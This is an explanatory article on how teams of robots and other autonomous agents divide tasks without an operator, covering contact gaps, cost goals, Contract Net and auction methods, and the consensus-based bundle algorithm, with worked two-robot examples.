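# How autonomous agents divide tasks among themselves without human supervision, and what can go wrong

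## The problem of sharing out work when no operator can be asked

Task allocation means deciding which member of a group does which task, such as which warehouse robot fetches which crate or which satellite photographs which stretch of coast. Researchers call the members agents, meaning robots, spacecraft or programs that choose their own actions based on what they sense and the messages they receive. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that is responsible for it and can command it when they are in contact. Roboticists have worked on task allocation since the 1990s. In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) put the central question as "which robot should execute which task?"

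In spaceflight, operators on the ground have traditionally assigned the work. They write a sequence, a timed list of activities, and the spacecraft executes it. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Russino and colleagues, 2025) explains that this scales badly to a group because the links between the machines are slow and low-bandwidth, each machine has its own battery and temperature to manage, and any of them may drop out for an hour or for good. Even a single vehicle loses time waiting for the ground. The Perseverance rover on Mars has sat idle for up to 28% of the time under plans that keep people in the loop.

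CADRE is a NASA mission that will send three small rovers and a fixed base station to the Reiner Gamma region of the Moon. Operators send up the boundary of an area to explore, but they don't assign the work within it. The team divides the unexplored part into as many pieces as there are rovers, gives each rover a piece, and redraws the pieces as the unexplored area shrinks. The amount of work each rover can take on keeps changing, because a hardware timer shuts all four machines down at 25 and 55 minutes past each hour, and around lunar noon a rover can drive for only a few minutes before its processor passes its 65 °C limit. So far the team has worked only in tests on Earth. Kanjumba (2026) gave late 2026 as the launch date of IM-3, the lander mission that carries the rovers, but by mid-November *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (Jspace News, 2026) listed it for early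 2027.

### Out of contact, or merely unsupervised

Distance is the simplest reason why agents have to divide work without asking an operator. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and the reply takes as long again. A satellite in low Earth orbit is much closer, but it stays above the horizon of any one ground station for only about ten minutes at a time, and an operator with a single station may get only a handful of these passes a day. Operators can calculate these delays and gaps in advance, but they can't predict when someone will deliberately drown out the radio link, which is called jamming, or how long it will last.

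Some decisions also come too fast for people, even when the communication link is good. Gerkey and Matarić report that robot soccer teams reconsider which player fills which role about ten times a second. CADRE's planner checks its plan once a second and commits a task to a rover five seconds before the task starts. A person could watch these decisions but could hardly approve each one.

A contact gap is a period in which agents cannot reach their operators, or must act before an answer could arrive. It differs from a situation in which the operator could step in but chooses not to. *Decentralized Decision Making* (Benjamin, 2023) describes software for unmanned boats that operate in the second situation. The operator switches on any set of boats, wherever they are, and tells them to start. In field trials with four boats, a single command to form a convoy was enough for the boats to auction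 the lead position among themselves, then each place behind it in turn. The operator can still change the goal later. CADRE also mostly fits the second situation, since ground operators can exclude a rover from an experiment if it fails or needs investigation.

Whether an operator can reach the team matters most when something goes wrong. If a reachable team divides its work badly, the damage lasts until somebody notices and sends a correction. During a gap in contact, nobody can send one, so the agents must already have every rule they need for breaking a tie, dropping a task or giving up.

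### Two robots on a line

To prefer one allocation over another, agents need a number to compare. Gerkey and Matarić define the utility of robot R for task T from the expected quality Q of the result and the expected cost C of getting it:

U = Q − C, if R can do T and Q is greater than C; otherwise U = 0.

If robots are compared by quality minus cost, a robot that would do a job with quality 20 at cost 10 is as good a choice as one that would do it with quality 15 at cost 5. When every robot would do the job equally well, the choice depends only on cost, which for mobile robots is often just distance.

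An example with two robots and two tasks shows most of what can happen. Robot 1 starts at 0 on a line and robot 2 at 9. Task x is at 4 and task y is at −5. A robot's workload is the distance it travels from its starting point through all its tasks, in whichever order is shorter, with no return trip. The tasks can be divided between the robots in four ways.

| Split | Robot 1 travels | Robot 2 travels | Total | Longest route |
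|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 takes x, robot 2 takes y | 4 | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| Robot 1 takes y, robot 2 takes x | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Robot 1 takes both (x first) | 13 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Robot 2 takes both (x first) | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The best split sends robot 1 to y and robot 2 to x, for a total of 10 and a longest route of 5, even though robot 1 starts nearer to both tasks. A rule that gave each task to the nearest robot would send robot 1 to x and then to y, for a total of 13, while robot 2 stood still.

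The last two columns correspond to the two goals that researchers use most. MinSum minimizes the total cost over the team, and MinMax minimizes the cost for the most burdened agent. *Optimized Algorithms for Multi-Agent Routing* (Kishimoto and Sturtevant, 2008) studies both under nearly the same names and counts a robot's path as the table does. Here one split happens to be best for both goals. If y lay at 5 instead of −5, one robot could visit both tasks for a total of 5, while sending one robot to each task would cost 4 + 4 = 8, but no robot would travel more than 4. A team short of fuel should take the first option and a team in a hurry the second. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (Aziz, Pal and colleagues, 2022) lists further goals, such as completing as many tasks as possible when the team cannot complete them all. An agent cannot work out which goal to pursue from the positions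 of the robots and tasks, so the operator has to choose it beforehand.

Agents that divide work by negotiation usually exchange bids, which state an agent's cost or value for doing a task. The useful figure to bid is often the marginal cost, the extra cost of adding one task to those the agent already holds. Robot 2's cost for task y is 14 if it holds nothing else. If it already holds x, the marginal cost of y falls to 14 − 5 = 9, because the trip to x has brought it part of the way. Robot 1's marginal cost for y rises instead, from 5 when it holds nothing else to 13 − 4 = 9 once it holds x. A bid on y is therefore out of date as soon as the bidder wins x.

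### Kinds of allocation problem

Gerkey and Matarić sort allocation problems by three properties:

- whether a robot can do one task at a time (ST, single-task) or several at once (MT, multi-task);
- whether a task needs one robot (SR) or may need several (MR);
- whether the agents assign only the work in front of them (IA, instantaneous assignment) or also plan for later work (TA, time-extended assignment).

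Researchers still label their problems with these codes. *Local Solution Repair for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery* (2026) deals with ST-SR-TA, in which each robot works through a schedule of one-robot jobs. *Collaborative Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Through Iterative Clustering* (2026) deals with ST-MR-IA, and gives the example of a rescue that a single drone may be unable to complete, in which case sending only one brings no benefit.

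The label is a good guide to how hard the problem is. If each robot takes exactly one task, as in the first two rows of the table, the problem is ST-SR-IA, and a standard procedure called the Hungarian method finds the best answer quickly. Gerkey and Matarić solved cases with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second on an ordinary processor of the time. If robots may hold several tasks in sequence, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Kishimoto and Sturtevant tested their approximate method with 5 robots and 50 targets, which can be divided among the robots in 5^50 ways (nearly 10^35), not counting the different orders in which each robot could visit its targets.

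The two-robot example does not quite fit the scheme. The three properties describe problems in which each task's value is independent of what else the robot does. Gerkey and Matarić place route-dependent costs outside their classes and treat such cases as a version of the travelling salesperson problem with several salespeople. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* (Korsah, Stentz and Dias, 2013) later extended the scheme to cover them. As Aziz and colleagues summarise it, the extension distinguishes tasks with no dependencies, tasks whose costs depend on the same agent's schedule, tasks that depend on other agents' schedules, and more complex cases. The example belongs in the second group, because the cost of y depends on whether the same robot also visits x.

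Even without an operator, one agent can collect the others' figures and compute the allocation for the whole team. Gerkey and Matarić thought this was probably the better choice for teams of fewer than about 200, and CADRE works in a similar way, with a leader that the machines elect from among themselves. Picard (2025), in *Multi-agent Coordination using Distributed Constraint Optimization and Auction-based Techniques*, gives autonomy, privacy and robustness as reasons to distribute the decision among the agents instead.

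### One goal or several principals

Adding up the resources two robots use makes sense if the total matters to somebody, as it does in a team with one shared goal. In such a team, losing a unit of robot 2's battery charge is as bad as losing a unit of robot 1's, and reporting a false figure would benefit neither robot.

Suppose two firms own the robots. Each firm is a principal, a person or organisation whose interests an agent represents in a negotiation. Both firms need both tasks done, and each pays for its own robot's travel. The best split costs each of them 5, but either firm would pay nothing if the other's robot did both tasks. Each firm therefore wants to pay less for its own robot's travel, even if the total rises. Each also has a motive to exaggerate, perhaps by reporting a weak battery that the other firm cannot inspect. The same conflict arises when two satellites under different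 operators are on course for a close approach and one has to use fuel to move, and when programs haggle over a price for a buyer and a seller.

Much of the theory of task allocation assumes that the agents are a team working toward a shared goal. Gerkey and Matarić call an allocation optimal if no other allocation would give higher overall utility, given all the information in the system combined. But agents that act for different principals may never share their information honestly, and perhaps none of them is trying to maximize overall utility.

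### What a sound settlement needs

An agreement among agents about how to divide work is sound if every task has someone to do it, all the agents have the same record of who does what, the terms reflect what the principals want, and the agents then carry it out. An agreement can meet any three of these conditions and still fail.

An orphaned task is one that no agent will do, often because each agent's records show it assigned to another. Formal models do not always rule this out. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) requires that each task go to at most one robot, "to prevent redundant efforts", but this rule also allows a task to go to no robot. Gerkey and Matarić's equations for the simplest class require exactly one robot per task. A team that lacks the fuel or time to cover every task should at least record which ones it has dropped, so that the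 operator finds out when contact returns.

The opposite fault is a duplicate task, which two or more agents each record as their own. (A rescue that needs two drones is not a duplicate if both drones' records list both of them.) A single disagreement can cause both faults. Suppose robot 1's record contains the first row of the table and robot 2's record contains the second. Each record is a complete allocation that covers both tasks, so an inspector who saw only one would find nothing wrong. But both robots drive to x, and neither plans to visit y. This sort of danger led Rabideau and colleagues to decide against letting every rover plan from its own copy of the shared information. Obstacles on the lunar surface can disrupt the radio links, and the resulting miscoordination can be hard to diagnose. CADRE tolerates differences between the copies because only the leader plans.

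Agents can also agree on the wrong allocation. Gerkey and Matarić warn that if a utility calculation leaves out something that counts when people judge the result, the effects can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic". The robots in the example minimise distance, but a total of 10 does not make the allocation a good one if the operator needed y before dark, or if the ground near y is too soft for robot 1. *Collaborative Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Through Iterative Clustering* explicitly assumes that the benefits, the robots' capabilities and all locations are fully known. This is reasonable for studying an algorithm, but during a contact gap nobody can tell the agents that the assumption has stopped being true.

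Even after tasks are assigned, they may not get done. On each CADRE rover, a local controller can delay a task or declare it failed if the battery or temperature is out of bounds. It reports the failure to the leader, which plans again. This handles breakdowns within a team, but an agreement between agents with separate principals can also collapse because one side does better by leaving. Say robot 1 drives to y as agreed, and robot 2's firm then cancels its own robot's trip before it sets off, saving 5. Robot 1 is now at −5. If its firm still needs x done, the robot has to travel another 9, for a total of 14, which is one more than if it had agreed to do both tasks from the start.

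## How agents bid for tasks

In an auction for tasks, each agent works out how much of its own resources a task would use and sends the others only a number or a short description of what it can do, and the best offer wins. Artificial intelligence researchers have studied such auctions since *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) set out rules for sharing work among computers on a network.

### The Contract Net, message by message

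In the Contract Net, an agent with a task to hand out is that task's manager, and the agent that takes it on is the contractor. Neither role is permanent. A contractor can split its task and offer the parts to other agents, which makes it a manager too. Smith's worked example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. One of its nodes, node 25, can process signals but has no sensors, so it needs other nodes to supply the data.

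| Message | Contents in the example | What the manager now knows | What the other nodes now know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, from node 25 to all | Collect signals; bidders need a sensor and a position in area A; bids must list position and sensors; deadline 17:30 on 28 February 1979 | Nothing yet about who is available | The type of task, the manager's position and the deadline |
| Bid, from node 42 to node 25 | Node 42's position, two sensors of type S and one of type T | What node 42 can offer, and how it compares with other bidders so far | Node 42 does not know who else has bid |
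| Award, from node 25 to node 42 | Use sensors S1 and S2 | Which node it has chosen | Node 42 knows it has the task; the losers hear nothing |
| Report, from node 42 to node 25 | The signal data | The result, partial or final | Nothing new |

The manager can award the task as soon as it receives a satisfactory bid, even before the deadline. It does not notify the losing bidders, because Smith expected that to add a great many messages. A node that has bid and received no reply therefore cannot tell whether it has lost or the manager is still waiting for a better bid.

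A manager that receives no bids also cannot easily tell why. The suitable nodes may all be busy or may rank other tasks higher, or there may be no suitable node. Repeating the announcement helps only if a suitable node exists. Smith therefore let the manager demand an immediate answer, in which a node reports that it is busy, that it is ineligible, or that it ranks the task low.

The protocol works less well when an agent wins several tasks at once. Bids are binding, and an agent can have several outstanding with different managers. If more than one succeeds, the agent does the tasks in the order the awards arrived, so an urgent task may wait behind a trivial one. Winning one task can also make the agent's bid on another inaccurate. Suppose two managers offer tasks x and y from the two-robot example, and robot 1 bids 4 for x and 5 for y before it hears back about either. It beats robot 2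 on both and must now do both tasks, which will take it 13 rather than the 9 it bid in total.

Smith considered letting nodes refuse awards, which would add at least one message per task, and limiting each node to one outstanding bid, which would leave nodes idle while they waited for a deadline to pass. Smith chose the queue instead but called the choice tentative.

Users of the protocol also have to decide what makes a bid good. In the sensor network, contractors look for the nearest manager, while managers look for a good spread of sensor positions and types. No step checks whether the contracts allocate tasks well across the whole network. Smith also assumes that messages are delivered reliably, but robots with poor radio links cannot rely on this.

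### Three ways to auction several tasks

*The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination* (Koenig, Tovey and colleagues, 2006) compares three types of auction for robots that must visit a set of places while keeping their total travel distance low.

In parallel single-item auctions, every task has its own auction and all the auctions run at once. A robot bids its distance to each task as if it had no other tasks, which is why robot 1 bid too low on x and y. The loss can be far greater than in that example. If ten robots stand in a row, each 100 m from the task opposite it, and neighbouring tasks are 1 m apart, each robot wins the task opposite and together they travel 1,000 m. One robot could have visited all ten tasks in 109 m. The ratio between the two totals grows without limit as the number of robots and their distance from the tasks both increase.

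A combinatorial auction avoids this by letting robots bid on sets of tasks. In the two-robot example, robot 1 bids 4 for x, 5 for y and 13 for both, while robot 2 bids 5, 14 and 14. The auctioneer picks the combination of bids that covers both tasks with the lowest total, which is the best split. If the robots bid accurately on every set, the auction always produces the best total.

When robots bid on sets of tasks, the number of possible sets quickly becomes a problem. Two tasks make 3 possible sets, ten make 1,023 and fifty make about 10^15. To calculate its bid for just one set, a robot has to find the shortest route through all the tasks in it, which is NP-hard. Choosing the best combination of bids is also NP-hard.

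Robots can save effort by bidding on only some of the sets, but they have to choose them well. *Tutorial on Auction-Based Robot Coordination at ICRA 2006* (Dias, Jones and colleagues, 2006) reports a test with three robots and 20 targets in five clusters. When the robots bid on every set of up to three targets, they sent about 20,500 bids and ended with a total distance of 248. When they repeatedly split the targets into two groups that were far apart and bid on each group, they sent only about 1,100 bids and matched the optimal distance of 184. Parallel auctions gave a distance of 427.

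The third type is the sequential single-item auction, which awards one task per round. Every robot bids on each remaining task, the lowest bid of all wins, and the robots bid again on what is left. A robot bids its marginal cost:

bid(r, t) = PC(r, T(r) ∪ {t}) − PC(r, T(r))

Here T(r) is the set of tasks that robot r already holds, and PC is the length of its shortest route through a given set. Each award therefore adds as little as possible to the team's total route length at that moment. A robot needs to send only its lowest bid, and a new one only after a robot has won the task it bid on. The total number of bids never exceeds the number of robots times the number of tasks. If every robot receives every bid, each can identify the winner and the team needs no auctioneer.

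Awarding one task at a time also keeps the bids accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) uses single awards because, when tasks affect each other's value, accepting two bids together can bring less improvement than the sum of what each would bring alone.

All three auctions rely on robots bidding their true costs, which robots with different owners may not do.

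### Where the sequential auction goes wrong

On the two-robot line, robot 1 starts at 0 and robot 2 at 9. Task x is at 4 and task y is at −5. The auction takes two rounds.

| Round | Robot 1 bids | Robot 2 bids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x: 4; y: 5 | x: 5; y: 14 | Robot 1 wins x |
| 2 | y: 13 − 4 = 9 | y: 14 | Robot 1 wins y |

Robot 1 travels 13 units while robot 2 stays where it is. The best possible total is 10, so the auction makes the team travel 3 units more than necessary, even though every bid was correct.

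The loss occurs because the auction awards tasks greedily. In each round it makes the award with the lowest cost, ignores how that award will change later bids, and never reverses it. Giving x to robot 1 rather than robot 2 saves 1 in the first round, but it also moves the end of robot 1's route away from y, which raises robot 1's cost for y by 4, from 5 to 9. If the robots had auctioned y first, robot 1 would have won it at 5. Its marginal cost for x would then have been 13 − 5 = 8, so robot 2 would have won x at 5, and the team would have found the best split. The robots cannot tell from the first-round bids that this order is better.

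Researchers are still trying to improve on greedy bids. Two recent papers examine the consensus-based bundle algorithm, in which agents settle the winners without an auctioneer. Rodriguez, Tarawneh and colleagues (2026), in *Auction-Consensus Algorithm with Learned Bidding Scheme for Multi-Robot Systems*, note that the algorithm's hand-written greedy scores often lead to poor allocations, and propose that robots learn their bids instead. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports that the standard scores do not match the MinSum goal, and that in most variants of the algorithm agents still bid on tasks one by one.

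### How far from the best allocation

*Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2005) proves limits on how bad a sequential auction's result can be. For MinSum, the total is never more than twice the best possible. Koenig and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, sketch the proof, which compares the auction's result with the shortest network that links every task to some robot.

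Partway through the auction, the network contains the robots' starting points and the tasks they have won. Let e be the shortest distance from any of these points to a task still on offer. The robot whose route includes that closest point could drive from it to the task and straight back, adding at most 2e to its route, so the winning bid cannot exceed 2e.

Prim's algorithm builds the shortest network by adding the shortest available link at every step. The auction may award tasks in a different order, but the full proof shows that the values of e still add up to no more than the length of the shortest network. The best set of routes also links every task to a robot, so it cannot be shorter than that network. The auction's total is therefore at most twice the network's length, and so at most twice the best total.

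In the two-robot example, e is 4 in the first round and 5 in the second, and the shortest network has length 9. The winning bids, 4 and 9, are within their limits of 8 and 10. The auction's total is 13, below the guaranteed maximum of 20.

Koenig and colleagues show how MinSum can fall short of the optimum with an example that places a robot, a task, a second robot and a second task one unit apart on a line, in that order. The two robots tie for the task between them. If the second robot wins the tie, it also wins the other task and travels 3 units, while the best total is 2. The worst case for MinSum is therefore between 1.5 and 2 times the optimum.

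The proof assumes that travel costs are the same for every robot and in both directions, and that no detour is shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). Clinch, Wood and Manzie (2023), in *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation*, explain why researchers keep these conditions. Without the triangle inequality, finding a route within a fixed factor of the best is NP-hard even for one robot. If costs differ by direction, as they would for a rover that uses more energy uphill, the best guarantee they could cite for one robot was a route within a factor of 22 of the best, which is too loose to be useful.

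For MinMax, a robot bids the length of its whole route including the new task, rather than the increase. This is meant to spread the work, but in the two-robot example the allocation stays the same. Robot 1 wins x with a bid of 4, then wins y by bidding 13 against robot 2's 14. The longest route is 13, when it could have been 5. The guarantee is also weaker. Kishimoto and Sturtevant give it as 2n times the optimum for n robots, or 4 times for two robots and 20 times for ten, in a version where robots base their bids on networks like the one in the proof. Dias, Jones and colleagues add that no factor independent of team size can hold for the MinMax rule.

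Typical results are much better than the worst case. Dias, Jones and colleagues report these averages for two robots and ten scattered targets on a small map, with the best possible figure worked out separately for each goal:

| What robots bid | Total distance | Longest route |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in route length (MinSum rule) | 193.5 | 168.5 |
| Whole route length (MinMax rule) | 219.2 | 125.8 |
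| Best possible | 189.2 | 109.3 |

With the MinSum rule, the total route length is 2% above the best possible, but the longest route is 54% longer than it could be. With the MinMax rule, both are about 15% above their best possible values. For a team that needs to finish quickly, choosing the wrong bidding rule can therefore do more harm than the greediness of the auction.

Bids also depend on how accurately the robots estimate distances. Kishimoto and Sturtevant found that on their largest maps, the longest route was 34% longer when bids used distances that ignored obstacles than when they used distances from a simplified map that included them. On large maps, calculating distances on the simplified map could be about a hundred times faster than on the full map, and the resulting routes were only a few percent longer.

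Clinch and colleagues calculated how wrong each distance in their auction can be before the allocation changes. The margin in the two-robot example is small. If robot 1 overestimated its distance to x by a little more than 1, it would lose x to robot 2, and the team would happen to get the best split.

### MURDOCH and TraderBots

In *Sold!*, Gerkey and Matarić (2002) presented one of the early auction systems for robot teams, MURDOCH, a variant of the Contract Net. They wanted to know how robots that often fail could cooperate in noisy, changing surroundings. By 2005, robot teams had used auctions for work ranging from mapping to robot soccer, according to *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination*, a survey by Dias, Zlot and colleagues (2005).

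In one of its uses, two robots push a box towards a goal while a third watches. The watcher repeatedly auctions very short tasks, each a push on the left or right side of the box, and chooses the next ones based on how the last ones went. A pusher that breaks down should therefore delay the work only briefly.

Only robots without a task may bid in MURDOCH, so no robot can win a second task on an out-of-date estimate. But the result depends heavily on the order in which tasks arrive. In the two-robot example, if x comes first, robot 1 takes it. If y then appears while robot 1 is still busy, only robot 2 can bid, and the team travels 18, the longest distance of the four splits. If y comes first, the team gets the best split. Dias, Jones and colleagues say MURDOCH achieves at least a third of the best possible utility when tasks arrive one by one, but this guarantee does not apply when the goal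 is to minimise distance.

TraderBots, which Bernardine Dias developed at Carnegie Mellon University, lets each robot hold a schedule of several tasks. A program acting for the operator auctions the tasks at the start. It can award several tasks in each auction, which is faster but gives a worse allocation. The robots can then resell tasks to one another.

Reselling would repair the sequential auction's mistake in the two-robot example. If robot 1 gives up x, its route shrinks from 13 to 5, which saves 8. Robot 2 can do x for 5, so both robots gain at any price between 5 and 8, and the total falls to 10. Sometimes selling one task at a time is not enough, and the total falls only if two robots swap tasks or several robots trade at once. Dias, Jones and colleagues cite a result by the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm that a team allowed to make all these kinds of trade can reach the best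 allocation in a finite number of steps, though those steps may take more time than a working team has.

Reselling also helps when a robot is damaged. Dias, Jones and colleagues describe a trial in which a team of robots had 23 goals to visit. A robot that detected a fault in its laser or gyroscope auctioned all its tasks to its teammates. The average distance travelled rose from 121 m to 140 m, but the team still completed about 22 goals, compared with 21 when nothing had failed. A robot that stops working without warning cannot hold such an auction. Its teammates have to confirm that it has stopped working, find out which tasks it held, and look for other robots to do them.

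## How agents agree on the winners without an auctioneer

A sequential auction needs no auctioneer if every robot hears every bid. On real terrain a robot may hear only its nearest neighbours, so news of a bid passes from robot to robot and can be out of date when it arrives. The robots then need consensus, a procedure for reaching the same record by exchanging messages. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) combines consensus with greedy bidding in the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm (CBBA), where a bundle is the ordered list of tasks that one agent has claimed.

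### The records and the rules

Each agent keeps its bundle in the order in which it claimed the tasks, and a separate path with the same tasks in the order in which it will do them. It also keeps three lists about the whole team:

- the highest bid it knows of for each task;
- the agent that made that bid, whom it treats as the winner;
- timestamps showing when it last received news of each other agent, directly or through a neighbour.

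The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the first, each agent builds its bundle of tasks alone. For each task not yet in its bundle, the agent finds the place in its path where the task would add most to its score (reward minus cost). That gain is its bid, and the highest bid wins. The agent ignores tasks on which it cannot beat the winning bid in its record, claims the remaining task with the largest gain, and recalculates its bids. It stops when its bundle is full or no remaining task would increase its score.

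In the second phase, neighbours exchange their lists. Sao, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication*, summarise what an agent can do with each entry it receives:

- Update: it copies the neighbour's entry, for example because the neighbour has made a higher bid or has more recent news.
- Reset: it clears its own entry, leaving no winner and a bid of zero, because the two records conflict in a way that it cannot resolve.
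- Leave: it keeps its own entry, because its information is at least as recent.

*Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of a reset. Robot 1 has recorded robot 2 as the winner of a task, but then receives a message in which robot 2 names robot 1. Neither robot plans to do the task, so it would be left undone if both kept their entries.

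An agent that loses a task must also release every task it claimed after that one. It calculated its bids for those later tasks assuming it would do the lost task, so the bids are no longer accurate. It can claim the released tasks again in the next round with new bids.

### The two robots again

In the example of the two robots on a line, the robots are at 0 and 9, task x is at 4, and task y is at −5. Suppose each task earns a reward of 20, a robot's bid is 20 minus the distance the task adds to its route, and ties go to robot 2.

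| Round | Robot 1 bids | Robot 2 bids | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x: 16; y: 11 | x: 15; y: 11 | Robot 1 wins x; robot 2 wins the tie for y but must release it |
| 2 | x: 16 | y: 6 | Both records give x to robot 1 and y to robot 2 |
| 3 | x: 16; y: 11 | y: 6 | Both records give both tasks to robot 1 |

In the first round, both robots claim x and then y. Going from x to y adds 9 to either robot's route, so both bid 11 on y. Robot 1 outbids robot 2 on x. Robot 2 wins the tie on y but has to release it too, because it claimed y after x. Without x, going to y adds 14 to its route, so the task is worth only 6 to it.

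Robot 1 has not yet received word of the release, so its record still shows robot 2 winning y at 11. Robot 1 can match that bid but not beat it, and in round 2 it bids only on x. Robot 2 bids 6 on y. When they exchange messages, robot 1 replaces the old 11 with 6, while robot 2 ignores the 11 in robot 1's message because it has newer information about its own bid. After the exchange, both records hold the same complete allocation, but it is the worst of the four splits, with a total distance of 18. In round 3, robot 1 takes y with a bid of 11. The team ends with a total distance of 13, the same result as the sequential auction.

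The release rule helped here. If robot 2 could have kept y at its old bid of 11, the team would have stayed at 18. Johnson and colleagues justify the rule by the opposite danger, that losing an earlier task makes the others more valuable to the agent, so its old bids for them would be too low.

### Diminishing marginal gain

That assumption is called diminishing marginal gain. An agent's score for a task must never rise because it has claimed another task first. If c(j | b) is the agent's score for adding task j to bundle b, then for every other task k:

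c(j | b) ≥ c(j | b with k added at the end)

Robot 1 satisfies this condition because its score for y falls from 15 alone to 11 after x, and its score for x falls from 16 alone to 12 after y. Robot 2 violates it because its score for y rises from 6 alone to 11 after x.

Scores that account for travel can easily violate the condition of diminishing marginal gain. *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation* (Johnson, Choi and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an agent far from two tasks that are close together. The first task requires a long trip and the second only a short one, so the second gets the higher score. (Submodularity is the broader mathematical property behind diminishing marginal gain.) Robots gain most from bundling tasks in such cases. Some sensing work fits the condition better, since a second look at the same place usually reveals less than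 the first.

### What the algorithm guarantees

If scores meet the condition, the agents reach a shared allocation with no duplicate tasks within

N × D rounds.

N is the number of tasks or the number the team's bundles can hold, whichever is smaller. D is the diameter of the network, the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one agent to another. For ten robots in a row, each in radio contact only with the robots next to it, D is 9. If they have 30 tasks and enough room in their bundles for all of them, they need at most 30 × 9 = 270 rounds. The proof also assumes that the network is connected and does not change, and that all agents exchange messages in synchronized rounds.

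The proof, which Sao and colleagues restate, starts with the highest bid in the team. No agent can beat it later, because claiming other tasks first never raises an agent's score for a task. Every agent learns of the bid within D rounds, and the award is then permanent. The same argument applies to the highest bid among the remaining tasks, and so on. The final allocation is the same as if a central computer had repeatedly made the highest-scoring award.

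For two tasks and two robots in direct contact, the limit would be two rounds. The example took three, which is possible because robot 2's scores don't meet the condition.

CBBA also guarantees at least half the best possible total score, if the scores have diminishing marginal gain and the agents have accurate information about the world. When each robot takes only one task, the proof is short. Each greedy award rules out at most two awards in the best allocation, one that uses the same robot and one that uses the same task. Neither can be worth more than the greedy award, or the algorithm would have made it first. So the best allocation scores at most twice as much as the greedy one. The gap can be nearly that large. Suppose robot 1 scores 10 for task A and 9 for task B, while robot 2 scores 9 for A and 0 for B. The greedy method gives A to robot 1 and B to robot 2, for a total of 10, but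 swapping the tasks gives 18.

This guarantee is about scores, whereas the one for sequential auctions was about distance. In the two-robot example, the four splits score between 22 and 30, so a guarantee of at least 15 rules out none of them. Results are typically much better than half the optimum. Johnson and colleagues cite tests in which CBBA came within 93% of the optimum.

The size of the reward matters too, because agents don't bid on tasks that would lower their score. With a reward of 8 instead of 20, robot 1 would win x for a score of 4, but adding y would then cost it 9, more than the reward. Neither robot would bid on y, so it would be left unassigned, even though the best split would complete both tasks for a total score of 6. An operator who needs every task done therefore has to set rewards high enough to cover the cost of an awkward trip.

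Agents using CBBA can reach agreement even if their information about the world differs, because they compare bids rather than maps. However, a robot with a wrong map can win a task with a bid it cannot fulfil, and every agent will still record it as the winner.

The assumption of a connected network is harder to relax. *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (Pujol-Gonzalez, Cerquides and colleagues, 2018) describes CBBA as poorly suited to drones that patrol a large park and often lose contact with each other. In the paper's method, each request belongs to exactly one drone, which stays responsible for it until it completes the task or hands the request to another drone in range. The drones don't try to agree on a full list of winners.

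### Bids that never settle

Breaking the condition did little harm in the first example, but a small change to the layout makes the bids cycle forever. In the new layout, robot 1 is at 0, robot 2 is at 22, task p is at 10 and task q is at 12. The reward is 11. Each robot is 10 away from its nearer task and 12 from the other, and the tasks are 2 apart.

| Round | Robot 1 bids | Robot 2 bids | After the exchange |
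|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p: 1; then q: 9 | q: 1; then p: 9 | Each robot loses its first task and releases its second |
| 2 | None | None | The old bids of 9 disappear from both records |
| 3 | p: 1; then q: 9 | q: 1; then p: 9 | The same as round 1 |

Robot 1 bids 1 on p and, because q is only 2 further on, 9 on q. Robot 2, starting from the other side, bids 1 on q and 9 on p. Each robot's second bid beats the other's first, so both robots lose the task that made their second bid possible. In round 2, neither can bid. Robot 1 can't beat the 9 in its record for p, and going to q alone would take 12 off its score, more than the reward would add. Once the exchange has cleared the old bids, the robots start again with the same bids. They never reach an assignment in which one robot does both tasks, which would score 22 − 12 = 10.

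Johnson and colleagues describe the same cycle in general terms and warn that it is hard to detect and stop. A cycle can involve any number of tasks and agents, and a team that escapes one cycle may fall into another. They report that scores without diminishing marginal gain very often cause cycling in practice.

### Capping the bids

One remedy is to score every task by its distance from the agent's starting point, ignoring the other tasks in the bundle. The robots then stop cycling, but robot 1 bids only on p and robot 2 only on q, so their total score is 2 instead of 10.

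The 2009 paper suggested another, in which an agent never bids more on a task than it did in the previous round. Johnson and colleagues point out that this can fail. Both robots bid nothing in round 2, so neither can ever bid above zero again, and both tasks stay unassigned.

Their own repair, which they call bid warping, limits each bid by the bids already in the same bundle:

bid sent = the smaller of the task's true score and the lowest bid already in the bundle

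The agent still uses true scores to choose which task to add next. In the cycling example, robot 1 adds q after p because q's true score is 9, but it bids only 1. Robot 2 does the same with p. The robots tie on both tasks, and robot 2 wins the ties and keeps both. The bidding then stops at one of the two best allocations.

The bidding stops in general because each agent's first bid is now its highest. No agent can later beat the highest first bid in the team, so that award is final, and the agents can then settle the remaining awards one by one.

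Johnson and colleagues prove that, for every capped bundle, some score function with diminishing marginal gain would have produced the same bids. They conclude that CBBA's guarantees still hold, but for that apparent function rather than the true scores. Half the best apparent score may be far less than half the best true score. The guaranteed time limit is also doubtful. In the first two-robot example, the cap changes none of the bids. Robot 2 still bids 11 on y after x and later 6 on y alone. No single function with diminishing marginal gain could produce both bids, and the robots still need three rounds instead of two.

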